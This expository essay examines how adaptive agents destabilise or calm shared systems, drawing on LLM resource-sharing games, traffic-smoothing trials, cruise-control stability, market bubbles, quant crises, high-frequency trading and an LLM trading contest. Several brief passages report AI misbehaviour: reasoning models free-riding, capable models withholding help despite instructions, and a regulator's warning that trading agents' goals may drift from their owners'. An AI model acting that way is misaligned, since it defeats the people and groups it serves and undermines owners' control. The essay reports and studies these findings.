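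The agents weren't very intelligent either. Their language models had 124 to 410 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in current leading models, and only predicted the next digit in a series of past demand figures. The models never learned. A separate program adjusted whether each agent followed or opposed its model's forecast, and another sorted agents into "tribes" with similar tendencies. At a capacity of 2, adding tribes to agents that already adapted lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points. This comparison is fairer because neither population had the right rate.

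Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* cites Mori and Johnson (2026) to show that larger models have the same problem. In that study, four agents shared a resource that could serve two, and this time they knew both numbers. Larger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller models did so in 53.8%. If each agent had requested it at random half the time, they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

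But the agents' goal was to win points, and they won as many for staying away from an overloaded resource as for using one with room. Under those rules, neither option earns more points on average when every agent makes a request about 65% of the time, which overloads the resource in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to that figure, so their result may reflect the incentives more than their reasoning. The larger models did do worse, but Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the runs also differed in the personalities they gave the agents and in how they added randomness, so model size may not be the cause. Personality had a very large effect. When three agents shared a resource that could serve one, the overload rate was 25% for agents described as cautious and 89% for those described as optimistic.

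### Sharing a lake

The best evidence that capability helps comes from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which introduces GovSim, a set of simulations for testing whether language models can preserve a shared resource. In one scenario, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake recovers completely each time and each agent can catch 120 tons in a year. If each takes 20, the fish are gone in the first month. The agents see one another's catches and can talk before the next month.

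Most of the weaker models among the 15 tested used up the shared resource in the first month. GPT-4o preserved it for all 12 months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4 Turbo in 40%. Models that were better at forming beliefs about the other agents tended to make the resource last longer (correlation 0.83), though with so few models, another ability could explain both. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) confirmed which models succeed and found that DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4 Turbo.

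Letting the agents talk to one another reduced overuse by 21%. Telling each agent what would happen if everyone took as much as it was about to take, which the researchers call universalization, also helped. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves this hint out of its own GovSim tests because the hint gives agents reasoning they should be able to do themselves. Cooperation was also fragile. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53% to 33%.

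*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most GovSim failures to weak reasoning about long-term consequences, and cites later work in which agents preserved a resource better when they explicitly considered the future. Newer models still show this weakness. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a model drew on a shared energy reserve that refills fastest at a middle level. The agents couldn't talk or see what the others had taken. GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.3 all preserved the reserve when their demand was no higher than its maximum refill rate, and all ran it down when demand was 10% or 20% above that rate.

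The agents could have avoided this by using less. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even selfish users would have preserved the reserve if they valued service in the next round 95% as much as service in the current one. The agents behaved as if they valued future service much less than that. As in Johnson's experiment, problems arose when capacity was scarce, but here all the agents would have been better off taking less.

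Capability doesn't guarantee cooperation even when cooperating is easy. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents to help one another when they could do so at no loss to themselves, and several capable models still withheld information. Small incentives for sharing fixed much of this. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports in its subtitle that reasoning models "become free-riders" in games where each player can contribute to a common fund. By contrast, *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) found that agents dividing up a network's capacity tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds.

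### When anticipating others helps

Agents do best on the lake when they all make the same choice, and on the roads when they make different ones. The best choice on the lake is for each agent to take 10 tons, which an agent can work out by asking what would happen if all the others did as it does. Copies of one model that reason this way will all take 10 tons. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found, in about 53,000 games between language models, that identical reasoning helped two copies when they gained by making the same choice and hurt them when they had to choose differently.

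When copies of a model choose between two roads, reasoning about what the others will do leads to no stable answer. If an agent expects everyone to take the north road, it should go south. But every copy can work that out, so it should go north after all. Each further step of reasoning reverses the choice, and copies that stop at the same step choose the same road. This may be why extra reasoning helped one GPT model and hurt another.

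On the roads, anticipating others works when an agent differs from them. People in the mixed groups could exploit the agents' habit because they didn't share it, and warning a quarter of the agents offset the habits of the rest.

A driver can also choose a road without a forecast, by flipping a fair coin each morning. The two roads' travel times always add up to the same total, so this driver averages 60.8 minutes whatever the other 49 drivers do. A driver who predicts the others' choices correctly can do better, but the 50 agents that all acted on the same prediction averaged 95 minutes.

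## Trials of machines designed to calm a group

The agents on the two roads each tried to shorten their own trip. Engineers have also built machines to steady a whole group and tested them among real drivers and volunteers. The successful trials are the strongest evidence that software can dampen a collective instability, although most of these machines adapted very little.

### Jams without a cause

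In dense traffic, cars often have to slow or stop when there is no accident or roadwork ahead. One driver brakes slightly, the next reacts a little late and has to brake harder, and a wave of braking travels backward along the road. Suppose the first driver slows by 5 mph and each driver behind slows 1.2 times as much as the one in front. The fifth follower then slows by 12 mph and the tenth by 31 mph, which in slow traffic means stopping. If each slowed only 0.8 times as much, the tenth would slow by about half a mile per hour.

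Engineers call a line of cars string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if it grows. As with the two booksellers, the outcome depends on whether the multiplier at each step is below or above 1.

### One car in a ring

In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues had 21 cars drive around a 260-meter single-lane ring. They told the drivers to act as if in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened, so that nobody would smooth the traffic on purpose. A stop-and-go wave formed after 79 seconds. At 126 seconds, a program took over one car's speed while a person kept steering. The program held a set speed whenever that was safe and slowed the car when it got too close to the one ahead.

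A controlled car that drives at the average speed of the traffic lets a gap open when the car ahead speeds up. When the car ahead brakes, the gap closes and the controlled car hardly has to brake. The cars behind it have less to react to.

| Set speed of the controlled car | Standard deviation of speeds (m/s) | Hard braking per car per km | Fuel (liters per 100 km) | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
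| No control, wave present | 3.31 | 8.58 | 24.6 | 1,827 |
| 6.5 m/s | 1.69 | 3.45 | 18.0 | 1,780 |
| 7.0 m/s | 0.67 | 0.21 | 15.0 | 1,915 |
| 7.5 m/s | 0.64 | 0.12 | 14.1 | 2,085 |
| 8.0 m/s | 1.56 | 2.50 | 17.7 | 1,952 |

When the controlled car drove at 7.5 m/s, speeds varied 81% less than when the wave was present, hard braking almost disappeared and the cars used 43% less fuel. At 8 m/s the controlled car was faster than the traffic, so it repeatedly caught up and had to slow down, and the wave came back.

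The researchers chose the program's speed by watching the traffic. In another run, a different program estimated the speed from the car's own average over the past 38 seconds, about one lap. Speed variation fell by 55% and fuel use by 28%, but slightly fewer cars got around the track per hour. In a third run, a trained human driver held a speed that an observer supplied, and speed variation fell by 50% and fuel use by 22%. Much of the benefit therefore came from driving at a suitable steady speed, which doesn't require a machine. These percentages may overstate the effect, since each compares the first period in which a wave appeared with the best period under control, in a single run.

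One controlled car can calm traffic more easily on a ring than on an open highway, because on a ring the disturbance keeps coming back to it. Suppose each of the 20 ordinary drivers amplifies a disturbance by 5% and the controlled car passes on only 30% of what reaches it. The disturbance grows to 2.65 times its size as it passes the ordinary drivers, but the controlled car then reduces it to 0.8 times its size at the start of the lap, so it dies out over repeated laps. On an open highway, the disturbance passes the controlled car only once. It then grows again among the cars behind and, at 5% per car, returns to the size it had before reaching the controlled car after about 25 cars.

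### A hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022, the team continued this line of research by putting 100 modified cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* describes how a central program sent each car a target speed over the phone network. A second program in each car adjusted the speed using the car's own sensors. Some of these in-car programs followed explicit formulas, while others were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. According to *CIRCLES*, the project's final report, the controlled cars made up somewhat more than 2% of the traffic around them.

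The most detailed measurement comes from a trial of one car controlled by an explicit formula rather than a learned policy. In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) used roadside cameras to track the vehicles around the car as it met a traffic wave. They compared the variance of speeds behind the car with the variance over the 1,400 meters in front of it.

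| Stretch behind the car | Speed variance, compared with in front |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
| Up to 400 m | −52% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

In another lane without a controlled car, the wave passed through undiminished. The effect is real but smaller than on the ring, since a 52% drop in variance is a 31% drop in standard deviation. It is also local, as oscillations reappeared about 600 meters behind the car. If cars in a lane are 20 meters apart, controlling one in 50 would put a kilometer between controlled cars and leave part of each lane unsmoothed. Smoothing the whole lane would take about one controlled car in 30.

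In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) trained the neural networks in simulation. A lead car replayed speeds recorded on the same highway, and a controlled car followed it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind. In one of their two designs, the network lost points for the fuel used by its own car and the cars behind it, for strong acceleration, and for badly chosen gaps. Only one car learned at a time, which ruled out the endless mutual adjustment that kept the drivers in routing games from settling.

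Jang and colleagues then simulated the controller they had chosen for the highway, with 4% of cars using it. In traffic with stop-and-go waves, the cars used 17–23% less fuel, depending on how the central program set target speeds. At a bottleneck they used 3% less, and in free-flowing traffic they saved nothing. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues also found savings of over 15% in simulations with many waves and controllers in 4% of cars.

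For the highway trial, *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars, not across the whole highway. These savings were estimated with models that calculate energy use from how a vehicle moves, and *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) notes that the project's energy results depend heavily on the accuracy of those models. The evidence that a controlled car can weaken a wave is stronger than the evidence for any particular fuel saving.

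### Cruise control in the showroom

Adaptive cruise control, which many drivers already use, adjusts a car's speed to keep a chosen distance from the car ahead. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. All seven were string unstable, meaning that changes in speed can grow as they pass back through a line of cars, at both the shortest and longest following distances.

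They confirmed this for one model by driving seven identical cars behind a lead car at 50 mph. When the lead car slowed to 44 mph, each car braked harder than the one ahead of it, by about 23% on average. The last car slowed by 25 mph, at which point its cruise control shut off and the driver had to take over.

Gunter and colleagues described each system with a formula for its acceleration:

k₁(gap − η − T × own speed) + k₂(speed of the car ahead − own speed)

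Here T is the time gap the system tries to keep, η is the distance it would leave at a standstill, and k₁ and k₂ are how strongly it reacts to a wrong distance and to a difference in speed. Ignoring delays in the sensors, a car that follows this formula never amplifies a small disturbance if

k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2

and amplifies some disturbances otherwise. With the values that Gunter and colleagues estimated, the left side is only between about 0.3 and 0.9. A longer time gap or a stronger reaction to speed differences would raise it. At its shortest setting, the model in the eight-car test would have to react about three and a half times as strongly to speed differences. Engineers have known how to design string-stable systems for years, so these results reflect a choice of design more than a limit of the technology.

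The results don't prove that cruise control makes traffic worse, because Gunter and colleagues didn't compare it with human drivers, who amplify disturbances too. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019) found, in simulations based on a 2015 electric car, that some disturbances may shrink even in an unstable line. Cars introduced since 2018 may also behave differently.

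Still, the contrast with the Nashville test is striking, because both kinds of program control a car's speed behind another car. The Nashville team sometimes did this by adjusting the settings of the car's own cruise control. The programs differ in their designers' goals. A commercial system has to be safe and comfortable for the person who bought the car, and that goal doesn't include reducing how much the tenth car behind has to brake.

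### Bots that choose badly on purpose

A machine can smooth a wave by making one car's behavior more regular, but in a different kind of problem it can help by being less regular. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) gave groups of 20 a coloring puzzle. Each player was linked to a few others and could pick green, orange or purple at any time. The group had five minutes to get every linked pair of players onto different colors, and everyone earned more the sooner it succeeded.

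Players could see only their neighbors' colors, so a group could get stuck. Suppose two linked players are both green, and each also has an orange neighbor and a purple one. If either changes color, that only replaces one conflict with another. Somebody has to accept a new conflict for a while so that the other players can rearrange their colors.

In some groups, Shirado and Christakis replaced three people with bots that chose whichever color gave them the fewest conflicts. Some bots always did this, while others picked a random color 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied whether they placed the bots where they had many neighbors, where they had few, or at random.

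Only one of the nine combinations clearly helped. When bots held the best-connected positions and chose at random 10% of the time, groups solved 17 of 20 puzzles, compared with 20 of 30 for groups without bots, and the median time fell from 232 seconds to 103. The other eight combinations did not differ significantly from having no bots. In the best-connected positions, bots that never chose at random reduced the number of conflicts but prolonged the ones nobody could resolve alone. Bots with 30% randomness shortened those conflicts but created too many new ones. Bots with 10% randomness reduced the number of conflicts and also shortened the ones nobody could resolve alone.

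The one success in nine attempts could be luck. If the nine comparisons were independent and bots had no effect, at least one would still reach a p-value of 0.015 or lower about 13% of the time. But a test of all the groups together also showed a difference (p = 0.024). In a further experiment, 340 new participants knew that some players were bots, and their groups took about as long as those in the successful combination.

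Bots with 10% randomness also made well-connected people more willing to try a color that created conflicts, and people at the edges of the network less willing, which helped resolve conflicts far from any bot. The bots were as useful as three players whose colors the researchers had fixed in advance from a known solution, though the bots knew only their neighbors' colors. But the bots didn't learn, so someone had to choose the right amount of randomness, much as someone had to choose the right speed on the ring.

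*Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020) describes a later experiment in which even a single simple bot could increase cooperation by changing who was connected to whom.

### Who would choose to calm a group

The designers of the successful machines gave them a goal that covered the group, and knew what disturbance to expect. Stop-and-go waves are so regular on Interstate 24 that *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) could take more than 500,000 vehicle paths with such waves from nine weeks of weekday mornings. Nobody was working against the machines, because no driver profits from a traffic wave the way a trader can profit from a rival's forced sale.

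An agent that serves only its owner has less reason to calm the group. *Dampen the Stop-and-Go Traffic with Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes reducing traffic waves as building "altruism" into a car's objective. If all 25 cars in Jang and colleagues' simulated line saved equal amounts of fuel, the controlled car would get 4% of the total savings. Its owner would also have to tolerate other drivers cutting into the gaps it leaves.

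The owner loses little, though. In Jang and colleagues' simulation of stop-and-go traffic, the chosen controller lowered average speed by about 2%, from 40.1 to 39.3 mph, and raised fuel economy from 38 miles per gallon to at least 46. On a 20-mile trip, a driver with those averages would arrive about 40 seconds later and save about a tenth of a gallon. Many people might accept that trade, so calming traffic doesn't always require altruism.

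Owners would be less willing in free-flowing traffic. One controller that Jang and colleagues tested there cut fuel use by at least 25%, but only by slowing traffic from 72 mph to 52 mph or less. The team avoided this by using a different controller at high speeds. A collective goal can leave each member much worse off if it omits something they care about, such as getting to work on time.

The coloring puzzle avoided the problem of self-interest by paying everyone for the group's success. If players earned money only for avoiding conflicts with their own neighbors, a random choice would usually reduce the earnings of the player who made it. In a commentary on the experiment, the economist Simon Gächter proposed testing how the balance between local and group incentives affects the result.

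The most likely buyer of software that calms traffic may be the road's operator. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a system on Interstate 24 that sets speed limits using several programs trained by reinforcement learning, so individual car owners don't need to install anything. Regulators could also require cruise control to be string stable. Such a rule would be fairly easy to check, since Gunter and colleagues identified the instability by driving two cars, one behind the other.

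## Records of real markets

The Nashville researchers could compare the traffic behind a controlled car with the traffic in front of it, but nobody can rerun the technology bubble of the late 1990s without hedge funds, or the flash crash of 2010 without fast traders. Trading records can show who bought, who sold and who made money while a price was rising or falling sharply, but they rarely show what the price would have done if those traders had acted differently. The records are therefore better evidence of what capable traders choose to do than of the effects of those choices.

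### Hedge funds in the technology bubble

Hedge funds are probably as close as real investors come to the rational arbitrageurs of economic theory. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, reconstructed the shareholdings of 53 hedge fund managers from the quarterly reports that large investors must file with the US government. They picked the managers from lists published before 1998, so that later success could not affect the selection. They defined technology stocks as the fifth of Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales. These stocks quadrupled in value in the about two years before March 2000, then lost more than half of that gain by the end of the year.

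| End of | Technology's share of the funds' stocks | Technology's share of the whole market | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 16% | 14% | 1.1 |
| September 1999 | 29% | 17% | 1.7 |
| March 2000 (the peak) | 31% | 21% | 1.5 |

The funds bought most heavily just before the last and steepest part of the rise, when technology stocks nearly doubled in five months. The filings leave out short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also estimated the funds' total exposure from their monthly returns. Many funds sold short, but mainly to hedge against a fall in the whole market rather than in technology. Specialist short sellers began to bet against technology only after July 1999, and they held about 0.3% of all hedge fund assets.

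The timing of the managers' sales suggests they knew the stocks were overpriced. They cut back one stock at a time, often before its price collapsed, and never left the sector all at once. One quarter before the average technology stock peaked, the funds held 0.54% of its shares. By the end of the peak quarter they held 0.40%, and they went on selling. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar stocks by about 4.5% a quarter, while copying their other holdings gave no clear advantage. With only 12 quarters of data, luck could explain some of this. Still, the managers look much more like Abreu and Brunnermeier's arbitrageurs, who knowingly ride a bubble, than like Friedman's speculators.

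Two famous fund managers can only illustrate the danger of betting against a bubble or staying out of it. Soros Fund Management bet on a crash in early 1999 and, as its chief investment officer Stanley Druckenmiller later admitted, was "too early in calling the bursting of the internet bubble". In the third quarter it raised technology from less than 20% of its stocks to about 60%, and new money came in. Tiger Management sold nearly all its technology stocks that year and had the least exposure to technology of the large funds. Clients withdrew about a quarter of the assets of one of its main funds in the last three months of 1999, even though Tiger had doubled the notice period to six months. In March 2000, just as technology stocks began to fall, Tiger announced that it was closing, so it did not last long enough to profit from being right. Shleifer and Vishny had described this danger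 three years earlier.

It is less clear whether the funds made the bubble bigger. Judging by the filings, their technology holdings grew by about $5 billion in the third quarter of 1999, partly because prices rose. That is about 0.25% of the value of the technology stocks, and Brunnermeier and Nagel explicitly draw no conclusions about the effect on prices. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) studied a wider group of investors and found that hedge funds were the most aggressive institutional buyers, but mutual funds and independent advisers put in the most money. When prices started falling in March 2000, institutions sold broadly while individuals bought faster than before.

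### A bank in the South Sea bubble

In *Riding the South Sea Bubble*, Temin and Voth (2004) studied the daily trades of Hoare's Bank, a young London bank that traded South Sea Company stock in 1720. They argue that the bank knew a bubble was in progress, yet it bought the stock and made money. Unlike hedge funds, whose clients can leave, the bank had no outside investors to please. It also could have sold the stock short without the risk that short sellers of technology stocks faced. Temin and Voth conclude that predictable enthusiasm among other investors was enough to keep a well-informed trader from betting against the bubble, and that such traders may do so only when some event coordinates them.

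This removes two common explanations for why arbitrageurs fail to correct prices, but the evidence comes from one bank, and a bank that had lost everything would have been less likely to leave a long run of ledgers. Isaac Newton sold at a profit but then lost money after buying back in, at about twice his selling price according to Financial History (2018). *Credit Provision and Stock Trading* (Braggion) draws on every transaction in the shares of three major British companies that year. Investors who had taken out loans tended to buy after prices had risen and sell after they had fallen, and they lost heavily. Riding a bubble can be profitable, as it was for Hoare's Bank, but most of those who try it may do worse.

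### Funds that sold the same things

Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose partners included two Nobel laureates in economics, borrowed heavily to bet that small price gaps between similar bonds would close. The gaps widened after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. Other firms held many of the same positions, and each one that sold to limit its losses moved prices further and added to the others' losses. A group of banks rescued the fund that September. Its managers may well have been right that the gaps would close eventually, but they could not have kept their positions until then without help.

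In August 2007 something similar happened to funds that traded shares by computer. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, could not see the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type. Every day it gives each of N stocks the weight

−(R − R̄)/N

where R is the stock's return on the previous day and R̄ is the average return of all the stocks. If three stocks returned 2%, 0% and −2% yesterday, the strategy sells the first short, ignores the second and buys an equal amount of the third. It profits when yesterday's moves reverse.

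In ordinary times this strategy dampens price swings, because funds using it buy what others have been selling. Khandani and Lo suggest that its growing popularity may be one reason US share prices had become less volatile over the previous decade. But competition made the strategy less profitable, and funds borrowed more to keep up their returns. If a strategy's return falls from 10% to 5%, a fund has to hold about twice as many shares per dollar of its own money to keep earning 10% on that money, even before it pays interest. A 10% loss on the shares then costs it 20% of its capital.

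On August 7 and 8, many of these funds lost heavily while the stock market as a whole moved relatively little. Khandani and Lo argue that at least one large fund had to sell its portfolio quickly, possibly to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. Its sales lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned, and its purchases to close short positions raised the prices of shares they had bet against. Those funds then cut their own positions, which deepened the losses. On August 10, much of the price movement reversed, but funds that had already cut their positions missed part of the recovery. The press reported month-to-date losses of 5% to 30% at some of the most consistently profitable funds in the industry.

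Reducing risk after a large loss is a sensible rule for one fund, but it became dangerous because so many funds had used similar methods to build similar portfolios. The portfolios that overlapped most with the first seller's lost the most. When Khandani and Lo ran their simulated strategy on data from August 1998, it showed no sign of stress. The trouble in bonds that year had apparently not spread to this kind of share trading, though the connection between the two was much stronger by 2007.

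Khandani and Lo call their account tentative, and they later revised part of it. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2011), a follow-up with transaction data, traces the trouble to a brief round of selling on August 1 and a longer one on the morning of August 6, a day earlier than they had first thought. From August 8, traders who normally absorb temporary imbalances also withdrew for a while. The evidence fits forced selling well, but it is still indirect, and they never identify the fund that sold first.

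### Fast traders in sudden price moves

High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second and usually hold only small positions. They supply much of the liquidity in modern markets by standing ready to trade when others want to buy or sell. They mostly have no duty to do so and could stop whenever trading gets dangerous.

Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, checked whether they do. They looked at the most extreme 0.1% of short price moves in each stock. If the moves last ten seconds, a 6.5-hour trading day contains 2,340 of them, so about two per stock qualify on an average day. Most are therefore much smaller than a crash.

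Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that fast traders had caused extreme price moves. When a single stock moved sharply, the fast traders on average took the other side and absorbed the imbalance. When several stocks moved sharply at once, the fast traders took more liquidity than they supplied. Risk is a likely reason for the difference. A program that buys one falling stock can offset the position by selling related stocks, but this doesn't work when the related stocks are falling too, and losses on many positions add up.

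The result depends on how researchers define an extreme move. Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) studied 74 Nasdaq stocks from 2008 to 2010 and found that fast traders significantly worsened extreme moves lasting 1.5 seconds, while slower traders helped prices recover. They describe the fast traders' overall behavior as ambiguous. A program could sell in the first second of a fall and buy over the next nine, so that it would count as a stabilizer in a study of ten-second moves but not in one of 1.5-second moves.

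### Who cushioned the flash crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. At 2:32 p.m., an investment company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If volume doubled, it sold twice as fast, even if the extra trades came from programs passing the same contracts back and forth. In the first 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts.

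*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) uses records of every trade in these contracts, with codes for the accounts on both sides. It sorts the accounts by how they had traded over the three previous days. Sixteen were high-frequency traders, which had accounted for about 34% of all trading. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, around 5% of what the program meant to sell. A larger group of slower market makers never held more than 1,500. A group of traders can therefore take part in a third of all transactions but have little capacity to absorb a large sale.

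Both groups bought as the price fell. Shortly before 2:45, the fast traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had accumulated, and the price dropped further, while the market makers kept theirs. Most of the buying that slowed the fall came from a third group, which probably included many arbitrageurs, who bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares. Those share sales passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

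At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. By then, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts were left, less than 1% of the number that morning. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise. The pause required no judgment about what the index was worth, and it gave people and programs time to place new orders. The timing suggests that it helped stop the fall, though nobody can prove that the price would have kept falling without it.

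Researchers with complete records still had trouble deciding how much the fast traders were to blame. In an earlier draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders had not triggered the crash but that their responses "exacerbated market volatility". The more cautious published version compares changes in traders' positions with changes in price and makes no claim about which caused which. The fast traders' behavior was statistically the same during the crash as on the days before. They tended to buy in the same seconds that the price was rising and sell in the same seconds that it was falling. The slower market makers usually did the opposite, but their pattern changed during the crash.

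The fast traders didn't panic but kept to habits that made sense on a normal day and offered little support when someone had 75,000 contracts to sell. The program that began the selling supports the sceptics' view of such accidents, since it ignored price, and an agent that watched the price could have slowed down. But the programs that did react to events limited their own risk first, and a cleverer program with the same small limit on its position could not have absorbed any more of the sale.

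### Races measured in millionths of a second

When index futures rise in Chicago, existing offers to sell related shares in New York become slightly too cheap. The traders who posted those offers rush to cancel them while others rush to buy, and whoever reaches the exchange first wins, however small the margin. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured such races using messages sent to a stock exchange. These messages include failed attempts to trade or cancel, which ordinary market data omit, so the researchers could see who lost.

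Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute per stock, or around 500 in a trading day, in the shares of the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London market. The races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and together they made up about 20% of all trading volume. The average prize was about half the smallest amount by which a price can change. According to Chicago Booth's *The Empirics of High Frequency Trading*, six firms accounted for over 80% of wins and losses. The races cost investors about 0.5 basis points of the value they trade, or 50 pence on £10,000, and the sums at stake worldwide are about $5 billion a year. Eliminating the races would reduce the cost of liquidity by about 17%.

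This is one of the few real arms races between adaptive competitors that anyone has measured. A firm that pays for a faster link gains only until its rivals do the same. But these figures measure waste rather than instability, since everyone in a market can pay an extra half a basis point without prices swinging more widely.

The fastest traders send news between Chicago and New York by microwave, and heavy rain interrupts the signal. Sokolov (2017), in *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets*, compared trading during these interruptions with trading at other times. When the fastest traders lost their advantage, liquidity improved and volatility fell. Market conditions don't affect the rain, so this comparison is closer to a controlled experiment than anything else in these records. Liquidity also improved when one of the network companies changed its business model in a way that narrowed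 the speed differences between traders.

The race therefore seems to make prices somewhat less stable as well as wasting money. A trader who is likely to lose the race to cancel will offer worse prices or smaller amounts, which leaves less to absorb the next large order. The harm apparently comes from some traders being faster than others, since giving more traders fast connections also helped. However, these are effects on everyday trading, and we can't infer from a few hours of rain how the same market would behave in a crash.

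### Language models with real money

Public records of language models trading with real money are still sparse. In October 2025 the research company Nof1 gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies, in a contest called Alpha Arena. As Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains, the aim was to find out whether a model could trade systematically with minimal guidance and no special training. The contest ended on November 3. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances:

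| Model | Final balance | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the six models, all since replaced by newer ones, lost about 30% of their money. Their ranking is little evidence of skill, because 17 days is too short a test. By the formula that Scholl and colleagues used, two traders' annual Sharpe ratios would have to differ by more than 9 to tell them apart in that time, when even a difference of 1 is large.

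The contest gives limited evidence on whether different models act alike. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that all six models received the same prompts, yet Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini often bet on falling prices and Claude rarely did. Because each model had only one account, we cannot tell whether these differences reflect lasting habits or chance. The contest also cannot show whether such agents dampen or amplify price swings, because $60,000 is far too little to move the price of a major cryptocurrency.

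### What supervisors have seen and what they fear

Trading firms don't publish what their agents do, so the fullest recent account comes from a supervisor, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a central banking conference in June 2026, Breeden (2026) said the evidence suggests that firms mostly use autonomous AI in trading for lower-risk tasks such as research. She added that this "could change quickly".

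Everything else Breeden says in the speech about agents' effect on markets is a warning. Agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility when markets are already under stress, especially if their goals drift from those their owners gave them. Breeden cites no case of this happening. The concern is reasonable given August 2007, when funds with similar methods sold at the same time, but those funds did not use language models, and their borrowing caused much of the damage.

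In April, in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait and see" approach. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank's tests would concentrate on herding that could deepen a sell-off. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks, to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Researchers can change one feature at a time in a simulation, but simulated agents may not behave like the ones firms eventually deploy.

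Breeden also said that supervisors' existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person approve every action is unlikely to be realistic. Seers (2026), reporting the speech for Reuters, called this a potential shift after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough. Breeden raised two remedies for agents in trading. One is to write public goals into the agents' objectives, as the designers of the Nashville cars did. The other is a switch that would limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty models caused a meltdown.

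The flash crash is a reason to make such a switch cover the whole market. The five-second pause applied only to the futures. While their price was recovering, there were hardly any buyers for some individual shares and funds. Between 2:40 and 3:00 that afternoon, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.
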